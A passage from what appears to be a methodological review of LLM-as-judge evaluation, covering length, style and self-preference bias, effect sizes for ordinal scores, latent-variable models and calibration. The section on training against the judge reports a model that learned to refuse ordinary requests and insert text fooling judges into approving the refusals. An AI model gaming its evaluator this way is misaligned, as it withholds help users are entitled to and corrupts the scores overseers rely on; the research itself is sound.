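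Other evidence also suggests that length bias is now small for some judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found negligible length bias, below 0.011 on the audit's measure for every judge. In the paper's own experiment with seven judges, the correlation between a sentence's length and its grade was between 0.03 and 0.11.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a much stronger relation to length, but in ratings of verbosity itself. Three LLM judges and 151 people rated 25 models, and the correlation with the models' average word count was 0.87 for the judges' ratings and 0.44 for the people's. Much of that difference probably comes from noise in the human ratings, whose reliability was only 0.31. Ratings that noisy would correlate with word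 count at only about 0.56 (√0.31) even if the underlying relation were perfect. The result also doesn't show that judges reward verbosity, since a judge can rate verbosity by word count without giving wordier answers higher scores.

A researcher can lengthen an answer without changing its content and measure how much the score rises, instead of relying on correlations. Chen and colleagues tried to include such edits but had to drop them, because their three annotators couldn't agree on whether the longer sentences made the same claim. Some of the padding that a model added, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. After a filter removed such phrases, one annotator still thought that many explanatory additions changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. If careful readers disagree about whether extra words are irrelevant, no formula can determine how much of a score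 gap to subtract for them.

### Style

Fine-tuning, steering and system prompts can change a model's tone and formatting, sometimes deliberately. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined how much this affects judge scores on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as the anchor. They asked judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

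These correlations don't show that style determined the verdicts. The judges gave all their ratings in the same reply, so they may have rated an answer's style highly because the answer seemed good overall.

An experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more informative. They changed one aspect of every answer from their best-scoring model and regraded the answers with GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows what each loss would do to a score of 50.

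| Change to every answer | Loss of score | A score of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5 |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | 2 |

The judge penalised a sarcastic tone about seven times as heavily as a factual error. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the sarcastic version changed every sentence while the incorrect version changed one fact, and people may also dislike an obnoxious assistant. Compressed answers lost nearly two-thirds of their score, even though the instructions for compressing them were to keep all factual claims. An intervention that made answers briefer could therefore appear very harmful under such a judge without making them less accurate.

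Style can also create an apparent improvement. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers. To measure substance separately, they built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, all with known answers. They conclude that judge preferences don't track these measures. The judges and models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the style effect may have changed, but editing one property at a time would still work.

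Controlling for length and formatting may leave other shared preferences in place. Contreras also had the 25 models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and structuring answers helpfully, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings of their answers but only 0.18 with the human ratings. After adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation with the judges' ratings was 0.67. Judges and tested models may therefore share an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 25 models and a single test with p = 0.042.

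### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It cancels out of the comparison if the treated and untreated models are equally related to the judge, as they usually are when the intervention is a system prompt or steering. Fine-tuning on answers written by the judge's model family is riskier, because the treated model may learn to write more like the judge.

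The joint model's estimate for MT-Bench implies that GPT-4 would prefer an answer from its own family to an equally good one from another family 60% of the time. That estimate has no uncertainty interval, and another result in the paper doesn't fit it. Removing a bias in favour of related models should lower their estimated quality, but the paper reports that the correction raised it.

It is difficult to measure self-preference because a judge may choose its own answer for being better. Researchers therefore look at questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and count how often the judge still votes for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this test exaggerates the bias. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced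 the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and subtracted:

surplus = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
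| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries even more often, so the first rate does not by itself show self-preference. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of the measured bias to general difficulty in judging.

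A result that lost significance may still reflect real self-preference. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 9.4 points in mathematics, but the estimate is based on only 29 questions (p = 0.051). The surplus is often substantial for larger Qwen models.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a baseline without the judge's own answers, but compares answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. This definition is a weakness, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice that threshold. More capable models were often no less biased. Asking the judges to compare answers on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by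 31.5% on average.

Self-preference did not appear in Lin's exam study. The Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886, while the Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864 respectively. Both sets of judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, the Luna judges by a wider margin. With only one model from each family, this is weak evidence about judges in general, but it is consistent with Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is far from universal. A researcher can reduce the risk of self-preference by choosing a judge unrelated to the tested models and to any model that wrote their training data.

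### Does the judge respond to the relevant change?

A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have none of these biases, but its sensitivity in the decomposition would be zero, so it would miss every improvement. Validation therefore has to test both whether scores change when they should and whether they stay the same when they should.

Chen and colleagues call this construct validity, a term from psychology for whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. They tested it on one property, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A model made small edits to sentences, and three human annotators decided which edits made a sentence claim more than the evidence supports. Seven judges from different developers then graded the sentences. The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same under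 irrelevant edits.

On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | yes | 44.5% |
| Deleting the conditions of a finding | yes | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | yes | 21.0% |
| Changing the register | no | 5.3% |
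| Changing the format | no | 2.9% |

If fine-tuning taught a model to hedge where the evidence is weak, such judges might miss much of the improvement. Stopping the model from overgeneralising would probably produce a larger score gap, even if people valued the two improvements equally. The choice of judge would also matter, since the share of relevant edits that changed the verdict ranged from 9% for Llama 4 Scout to 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

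The test may understate how much an average score can detect, because its cut-off discards any change in a grade that is too small to alter the verdict. An average over hundreds of answers would include those changes. The figures also apply to only one property, and judges may respond better to changes in others, such as politeness or the correctness of code.

A judge with low sensitivity may still agree with a preference dataset, because some datasets are partly predictable from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. These predictors matched 62.4% of the preferences in RewardBench and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. RewardBench's designers tried to keep a preference for longer answers from helping a judge, but they overcorrected, and the shorter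 answer is now correct in 59.7% of pairs. GPT-4o was much more accurate than any of these figures in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so it must have used more than surface features. Still, a difference of a few points between two judges on such a dataset could come from how they respond to length.

### Training against the judge

When developers train a model to maximise a judge's score, changing an irrelevant feature becomes a way to raise the score rather than the side effect that the decomposition assumes. Training rewards a point gained through length or flattery as much as a point gained through quality. If the judge's biases are easier to exploit than the answers are to improve, the decomposition's bias term will grow faster than its quality term.

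Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this process in a controlled setting in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used reinforcement learning to train other models to score highly with the smaller judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

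When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned its maximum score of 9. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell steeply. The early gains were real by the gold standard, but the training judge's scores didn't show when they ended. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, similar in purpose to the one Wu and colleagues added to SAIL, didn't prevent it either.

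Ordinary validation would not have predicted this failure. After training, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning had an agreement of 0.88 with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers, where 1 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had an agreement of 0.86. Yet training a model against the larger judge led to a collapse in its gold-standard scores, while training against the smaller one led to very high scores. Agreement on existing answers is weak evidence of how well a judge will score the unusual answers that a model may find when it is trained to get high scores.

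The high gold-standard scores were misleading as well. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the smaller judge and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled judges into approving the refusal. The strategy also worked on the gold-standard judge, which was not used in that model's training, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against it.

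The strategy also transferred to a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5's 85.2% and o3's 92.4%. The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and pairwise verdicts instead of pointwise scores. A second judge is therefore a weaker check when the model was trained on the first judge's scores, because both judges may share the weakness that the model learned to exploit.

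Developers often train with one LLM judge and report results from another. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, for instance, has models improve themselves by acting as judges with the help of reference answers. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. References make judges more accurate, and these scores may reflect real improvement. But both benchmarks rely on LLM judges, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the training also taught the model to appeal to judges.

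Even without reinforcement learning, a researcher who tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one with the highest judge score is selecting for whatever the judge overrates, though 20 attempts offer far fewer chances to find a weakness than hundreds of training steps. Grading the chosen prompt on new questions would remove the part of its lead due to luck, but not the part due to the judge's biases. Reading some of the answers is a better safeguard against the most extreme cases. The Llama model's strategy misled two capable judges, but Liu and colleagues saw it consistently across the 100 examples they inspected by hand.

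## Which effect sizes can be reported when the spacing of scores is unknown?

A researcher may read a sample of the answers, find no bias that could explain the result, and still not know how the judge spaces its grades. The paper must report the size of the effect anyway. Some measures of effect size change when the researcher assigns the grades different numbers without changing their order. Others stay the same, but they measure something other than the average improvement in quality.

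### Five measures on the same scores

In the earlier example, relabelling the top grade from 5 to 4.5 turned an apparent gain into a loss. The untreated model scores 4 on every answer, while the treated model scores 5 on 60% of its answers and 3 on the other 40%. The table gives five measures of the effect under both labellings.

| Measure | Original grades | Top grade relabelled 4.5 | Question it answers |
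|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | +0.2 | −0.1 | By how many points did the average score change? |
| Cohen's d | +0.29 | −0.19 | How large is that change compared with the spread of the scores? |
| Cliff's delta | +0.2 | +0.2 | How much more often does a treated answer win than lose? |
| Share of answers at 4 or above | 100% to 60% | 100% to 60% | How many answers are at least this good? |
| Share of answers at the top grade | 0% to 60% | 0% to 60% | How many answers earn full marks? |

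Cohen's d divides the raw gap by the standard deviation of the scores, usually pooled over both groups. The variance is 0 for the untreated scores and 0.96 for the treated ones, which average to 0.48. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √0.48 ≈ 0.69, and d is 0.2 / 0.69 ≈ 0.29.

Cliff's delta compares every treated answer with every untreated one:

δ = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

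Cliff's δ runs from −1 to +1, and ties count as neither wins nor losses. Here the treated answers win 60% of the comparisons and lose 40%, so δ is +0.2, which equals the raw gap only by coincidence. The probability of superiority gives the same information in another form. It is the chance that a random treated answer beats a random untreated one, with ties counted as half, and it equals (1 + δ) / 2, or 60% here.

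The relabelling doesn't change Cliff's delta or the two shares, because they use only the order of the grades. For the same reason, they can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses. If 60% of the answers gained a clearer layout and 40% acquired a dangerous error, δ would still be +0.2. The shares at least show that some answers improved and others got worse, since one share rises by 60 percentage points and the other falls by 40.

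### Why dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help

Cohen's d has no units, but that alone doesn't make it comparable across judges and scales. Doubling every score doubles both the difference in means and the standard deviation, so d stays the same. This only removes the effect of the choice of unit and zero point, which is arbitrary even on an interval scale. Uneven steps between grades affect both the difference in means and the standard deviation, so d still depends on how the grades are spaced.

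The standard deviation also introduces new problems because it depends on things unrelated to the intervention. Suppose the intervention adds 0.5 points, and the quality of the answers and the judge's random noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and d is 0.35. If the researcher averages four scores per answer, the noise shrinks by half and d rises to 0.45, although the answers are the same. Adding very easy and very hard prompts lowers d instead, to 0.25 if the standard deviation of the scores rises to 2.

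*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that another ratio, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, also depends on the spread of the answers. The coefficient measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, rather than how reliable the judge is. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the answers next to any such ratio. Researchers can do this for d by reporting the raw gap and both standard deviations.

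Crowding at the top of the scale shrinks d less than it shrinks the raw gap. In the capped model from the section on ceilings, one extra unit of latent quality would give a d of 0.67 from any starting point without the cap. With the cap, d is 0.65 for a model that starts at 8 and 0.51 for one that starts at 10, a fall of about a fifth. The raw gap falls by more than half, from 0.84 to 0.37. The fall in d is smaller because d divides the gap by the spread of scores, and the cap shrinks both.

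When most scores fall on a single grade, d can instead be inflated. Suppose a judge gives an 8 to 95% of a model's answers and a 7 to the rest, and an intervention raises every 7 to an 8. The average rises by only 0.05 points, but the scores vary so little that d is 0.32, which is larger than in the main example.

### Using ranks correctly

A rank-based test such as the Mann-Whitney test can show that one group tends to score higher, and Cliff's delta measures how strong that tendency is. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, makes Cliff's delta its main effect size because Cohen's d is misleading for skewed data. Judge scores that cluster near the maximum are also skewed. *The Dice Roll Method* and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* both use the conventional bands for Cliff's delta, which label values below 0.147 negligible,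 below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything larger large.

The bands have no connection to what users care about. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes a δ of −0.28 as one kind of item scoring lower "noticeably more often", although that value is conventionally labelled small. If there were no ties, items of that kind would score lower in 64% of comparisons and higher in 36%.

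In most judge experiments, both models answer the same prompts. Cliff's delta ignores this pairing, so it can make a consistent improvement look weak. Suppose an untreated model scores 2, 5 and 8 on three prompts and the treated model scores 3, 6 and 9. The treated model scores higher on every prompt, but Cliff's delta compares every treated score with every untreated score. The treated model wins six of those nine comparisons and loses three, so δ is 0.33. The paired version subtracts the share of prompts where the treated model loses from the share where it wins, which gives +1. It is usually the better choice for an intervention, because it doesn't require a 6 on one prompt to mean the same as a 6 on another.

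However, the most familiar test for paired data, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, is not safe when the spacing is unknown. Syiem and Velloso point out that it requires equal steps between scores, because it subtracts the scores in each pair before ranking the differences. Applying it to ten prompts from the main example, with six gains and four losses, shows the consequence.

| | Rank total for gains | Rank total for losses |
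|---|---|---|
| Original grades: every change is 1 point | 33 | 22 |
| Top grade relabelled 4.5: gains are 0.5, losses are 1 | 21 | 34 |

The relabelling reverses the direction of the test. A sign test counts only the six gains and four losses, so its result stays the same. In Syiem and Velloso's sample of papers on human–computer interaction, 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps, and 61 of these were signed-rank tests. Some of the researchers probably chose the signed-rank test because they thought it didn't assume equal steps.

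*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares judge scores for different tiers of models on 30 scenarios. It first averages the repeated scores for each scenario, then draws 1,000 random samples of scenarios to find a confidence interval for δ. Resampling scenarios is right, because several scores for one scenario aren't independent evidence. But averaging the repeated scores brings back the assumption of equal steps, though only to a small extent. Taking the median of each scenario's scores would mostly avoid that assumption.

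Rank-based measures have two further limits. They reach their maximum quickly. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, a paired measure would be close to +1 for both the judge and the human, although the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's. They also protect only against relabelling the scores a judge has already given, not against changes in how it scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared judges with people using the rank-biserial correlation, a close relative of Cliff's delta. With a scale from 0 to 1, 13% of judges differed from people by at least 0.30 on this measure, compared with 47% with a scale from −3 to 3.

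Ranks can also be informative across several models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had three models act as benchmarks for one another's translations, and replaced the raw scores with rankings because the metrics used different scales. On Bemba-to-English translation, Claude Opus 4 ranked itself 0.62 places higher than the other two models ranked it. Without ties, a model's average rank is one plus the average number of models ranked above it, so it needs no assumption about the spacing of scores. But, like an Elo rating, it depends on which other models are included.

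### What a cut-off does

Research on emergent misalignment usually reports the share of answers on one side of a cut-off. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four small models on advice that was appropriate in its context, such as keeping raw recordings from a wildlife survey. They then asked the models questions where similar advice would be harmful, such as whether a smart-home service needs consent to keep household recordings. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and answers scoring 70 or more counted as misaligned. On questions about gender equality, fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model.

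The share of answers that score above a misalignment cut-off has a clear unit, the percentage of answers, so one can say that misaligned answers became twice as common. But it treats all answers on the same side of the cut-off as equally bad. With a cut-off of 70, for example, a 71 counts as much as a 99, and a 69 isn't counted.

A cut-off of 70 is reasonable if it marks a real boundary, such as the point where a reviewer would block the answer. If the number is only a convention, moving it can change the conclusion. Suppose that 30% of one model's answers score 75 and 15% of another's score 95, with everything else near zero. The first model's misalignment rate is twice the second's at a cut-off of 70, but falls to zero at 80, while the second's stays at 15%. Two of the answers that Bakman and colleagues print scored 75 and 78, so both count as misaligned at their cut-off and neither would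 at 80. The problem is worse when a judge gives certain scores often, because a small change in the cut-off can then reclassify many answers at once.

Bakman and colleagues repeated their main analysis with cut-offs from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the overall pattern of more misalignment after fine-tuning held for all the models and topics. This is good evidence for the sign of the effect, but it doesn't show that the ratio between two models' increases would stay the same.

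Even at a fixed cut-off, such ratios depend on how one measures the increase. On questions about physical safety, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.9% to 18.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 25.8% to 31.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's increase is about twice Llama's in percentage points (11.4 against 5.6) but about four times Llama's in log-odds (1.11 against 0.27). Percentage points are the natural choice for counting harmful answers. Log-odds are more suitable for comparing how far fine-tuning moved each model, because a model that starts far from the cut-off can move a long way before many of its answers cross it.

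### From cut-offs to a latent scale

Ordinal regression, also called a cumulative link model, uses all the cut-offs together to estimate how far an intervention moved the answers. It supposes that each answer has a latent quality, which varies around the model's average according to some chosen distribution, usually the normal or the logistic. The judge gives grade k when the latent quality lies between two cutpoints, τₖ₋₁ and τₖ, so a scale with five grades has four cutpoints. If quality follows a standard normal distribution for the untreated model, then

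P(untreated grade ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ)

P(treated grade ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − s)

where s is the distance by which the intervention shifts latent quality. The cutpoints come from the data and can be any distance apart.

Suppose the untreated model's grades have the distribution below. Since 10% of its answers get a 1, the first cutpoint is −1.28, the value with 10% of a standard normal distribution below it. Another 15% get a 2, so the second cutpoint is the value with 25% below it, and so on. The last column shows how a shift of 0.5 would change the distribution of grades.

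| Grade | Untreated share | Untreated share at or below | Cutpoint above the grade | Treated share at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | −1.28 | 4% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | −0.67 | 12% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 30% | 80% | 0.84 | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | none | 100% |

The software takes both sets of grades and finds the cutpoints and the shift that make those grades most probable.

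The model uses a single shift, s, to account for the change at all four cut-offs, so it can be tested against the data. It does not fit the main example, where the share of answers at 4 or above falls while the share at 5 rises, because a single shift would move both shares in the same direction. The software would still return a positive estimate of s, so a researcher needs to compare the predicted shares with the observed ones.

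The shift is measured in standard deviations of latent quality, like a latent version of Cohen's d. It corrects for uneven spacing between grades, but it still depends on the judge's noise and on the mix of prompts. Adding a term for each prompt accounts for both models having answered the same prompts. It also reduces the remaining variation, which changes the unit, so shifts estimated with and without that term aren't directly comparable.

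Subtracting scores before fitting an ordinal regression brings back the assumption of equal spacing. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) used ordinal regression with a term for each human rater to compare three LLMs' answers with therapists'. The outcome was the rating of the LLM's answer minus the rating of the therapist's, from −4 to 4. This subtraction treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5. Entering the two ratings separately would have avoided the problem.

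### Models for several judges

If several judges grade the same answers, researchers can estimate a latent quality for each answer instead of only an average for each model. Fumiko Samejima's 1969 graded response model does this with a formula of the same form as *AGORA*'s. The log-odds that a judge gives an answer at least grade k are α(θ − bₖ), where θ is the answer's latent quality, bₖ is the judge's threshold for grade k and α is the judge's discrimination. A small improvement in quality near a threshold almost guarantees the higher grade when α is high, but grades are nearly unrelated to quality when α is near zero.

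The many-facet Rasch model from the section on ceilings gives every judge the same discrimination. The log-odds of grade k rather than k − 1 are the answer's θ minus the prompt's difficulty, the judge's severity and the threshold for grade k. When one judge grades answers A and B to the same prompt, only θ differs, so their log-odds differ by θ_A − θ_B. This difference is the same for every judge and at every step of the scale. If the data fit this pattern, that is a serious reason to treat θ as an interval scale.

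Followers of the Rasch tradition refuse to add parameters when the data fit the model badly. As Sachdeva and Boudol explain, they take a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the concept. Users of the graded response model are more willing to let judges differ in discrimination (α). This improves the fit, but the same difference in quality then produces a larger difference in log-odds for a judge with a higher α.

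### What these models found about LLM judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fitted the graded response model to seven judges. Each judge graded the same summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers or images with four versions of its prompt, which differed only in typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. The study tested whether each grade covered a similarly wide range of quality under all four versions, and how much of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than uncertainty. No judge met the study's standards for both on every criterion. On the fluency of summaries, the variation between prompts was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

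The study treats values below 0.7 on the second measure as evidence that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that this measure is another ratio that depends on how much the graded answers differ, so a good judge would score badly on a set of nearly identical answers.

*Diagnosing the Reliability* also measured the distance in latent quality between answers with the highest and lowest grades. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, this distance was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large for the judges as for people. On one image criterion, it was over four times as large for two of the judges. Dividing a judge's score gap by such a factor may not correct for exaggeration, because the study estimates θ separately for the judges and for people, each time assuming that quality has a standard deviation of about 1. If a judge gives its extreme grades to very few answers, those grades will lie further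 apart on this scale, which could raise the ratio even if the judge doesn't exaggerate differences.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the scores that 17 small open models gave to 1,600 news summaries, and another to scores from eight human raters. The LLM scale separated the summaries more precisely than the human scale did, with a reliability of 0.95 compared with 0.86, but the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest LLMs raised the rank correlation to 0.69. A precise latent scale therefore shows that the judges agree on something, but that may not be what people mean by quality.

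The models do correct for real differences between judges. Sachdeva and Boudol placed 33 LLMs on a scale built from human ratings of hateful comments, and found that more capable LLMs tended to be more reluctant to call a comment hateful (r = 0.52). In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, the corrected and uncorrected rankings of LLMs on MT-Bench had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair in ten changed order. These studies estimated severity, consistency and rankings, but none tested whether an intervention's latent effect varies less between judges than its raw score gap.

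### What the models assume in return

Latent-variable models need assumptions to derive an interval scale from ordinal data, usually including that a single dimension of quality lies behind the grades. *Accounting for Bias* lists this assumption as a limitation of its latent-variable model, since an evaluated model can be better at one kind of task and worse at another. Cong and colleagues gave each summary one latent quality for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance together. A fluent summary with invented facts fits such a scale poorly. The LLMs' grades for factual consistency did differ most from the latent-variable model's predictions, with 75% of cases above the typical error, compared with 35% for coherence.

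The shape of the distribution is a more basic assumption, because it determines the spacing. In the table of cutpoints, grade 4 covers 0.84 units of latent quality and grade 2 covers 0.61, so grade 4 is 1.4 times as wide. If we replace every latent quality x, and every cutpoint, with eˣ, the model predicts exactly the same grades, but grade 4 becomes 5.7 times as wide as grade 2. We can't tell from the grades which version is right. One reason to prefer the normal version is that the intervention adds the same amount to every answer's quality on that scale, while on the other scale it multiplies every answer's quality by the same factor. If many different interventions fit as simple shifts on one scale, that scale is at least convenient, because researchers can add effects together on it.

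The sign of the effect can be reported with more confidence than its size. If the intervention shifts all the answers up by the same amount, the treated model is ahead at every cut-off, and changing the spacing of the scores cannot reverse that. If the intervention also changes the spread, Bond and Lang's argument about happiness scores applies, and even the sign may depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

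Finally, the judge must use the same thresholds for both models. Suppose an intervention makes answers longer and the judge lowers every threshold by 0.3 for long answers. This has exactly the same effect on the grades as raising quality by 0.3, so the estimated improvement will include the bias. Researchers can use the statistical model to detect a change in how the judge uses particular grades, but not a uniform shift in the thresholds. To detect a uniform shift, they need evidence from outside the scores, such as answers that differ only in length.

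### A procedure for reporting an effect

A researcher can report much of this without choosing a latent model. The most useful addition to a paper is a table of how many answers received each grade, with and without the intervention. Readers can use it to calculate the raw gap, Cohen's d, Cliff's delta and every threshold share, and to see whether the intervention helped some answers and harmed others. The table doesn't show which answers share a prompt, so the paper should also give the share of prompts on which the treated answer scored higher, lower or the same, with a confidence interval from resampling prompts.

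The researcher can then recalculate the gap under several plausible spacings. Since the unit and zero point are arbitrary, the easiest way is to fix the lowest grade at 0 and the highest at 100 and vary the grades in between. The next table shows the results for the main three-grade example and for the shift of 0.5 on the five-grade scale.

| Spacing of the grades | Gap in the main example | Gap in the five-grade example |
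|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | +10 | +14 |
| Larger steps at the bottom | −7 | +12 |
| Larger steps at the top | +27 | +16 |

For the three grades, the larger step is twice the smaller one. For the five grades, the steps are 40, 30, 20 and 10, in that order or reversed. In the five-grade example, the effect stays positive and varies by about a third, so 14 is a rough guide to its size. In the main example, the raw gap shouldn't appear in the abstract.

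The plausible spacings depend on the use. For medical advice, where the lowest grade means a dangerous error, larger steps at the bottom make sense. For creative writing, a developer may want larger steps at the top because they care more about the difference between good and excellent. Fitted cutpoints from an ordinal regression can suggest another spacing. Researchers should choose the spacings and any cut-off before they see the results, because given enough options, they could find one that makes almost any mixed effect look like an improvement.

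## Can human ratings turn judge scores into a calibrated measure?

A researcher can calibrate a judge's scores by asking people to rate a sample of the answers and using their ratings to convert the scores. This avoids having to guess how the judge spaces its grades. Calibration depends on the quality of the human ratings, and usually also on the judge's scores having the same relationship to human ratings for both models being compared. Pass/fail verdicts are the simplest case, because a scale with two values has only one step.

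### Correcting a pass rate

A pass/fail judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, so

observed pass rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.2 × (1 − true rate) = 0.2 + 0.7 × true rate

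Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this equation for the true rate, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 55% of the untreated model's answers and 62% of the treated model's. The corrected rates are (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 50% and (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60%, so the observed gap of 7 points corresponds to a true gap of 10 points.

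If the judge's error rates are the same for all the models, its errors shrink every gap between pass rates by the same factor, here 0.7, so a researcher can compare two gaps as a ratio without correcting either. The correction is still needed to estimate the absolute size of a gap or the pass rates themselves. This judge overstates true pass rates below two-thirds and understates those above.

### When the two models have different error rates

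Suppose now that the intervention doesn't change quality, and people would pass 50% of the answers from either model. But the treated model sounds more confident, so the judge passes 30% of its bad answers instead of 20%. The judge then passes 60% of the treated model's answers and 55% of the untreated model's. Correcting both with the original error rates gives 57% and 50%. The correction widens the false gap from 5 points to 7 because it magnifies a bias just as it magnifies a real effect.

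To avoid this, the researcher has to estimate the error rates separately for each model, which takes many human labels. Suppose people label 200 answers from each model, about half of them acceptable, and the judge grades so many others that its own sampling error is negligible. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the estimate of the true 10-point gap then has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing the human pass rates on the same 400 answers, without the judge, would also give a standard error of about 5 points. If both models shared the same error rates, the researcher could pool the labels, and the standard error would fall to about half a point. Nearly all of the judge's benefit in this comparison therefore depends on assuming equal error rates, which the researcher can't check without many human labels.

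Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the ground truth. They used a tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction reduced the bias in all six win rates, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to confirm a ten-point improvement.

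They also calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even in the most favourable case, where the true pass rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

### Maps from judge grades to human grades

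For graded scores, the researcher needs to map each judge grade to a value on the human scale. Mean-and-spread matching shifts and stretches the judge's scores until their mean and standard deviation equal those of the human ratings, but it can't correct uneven steps between grades.

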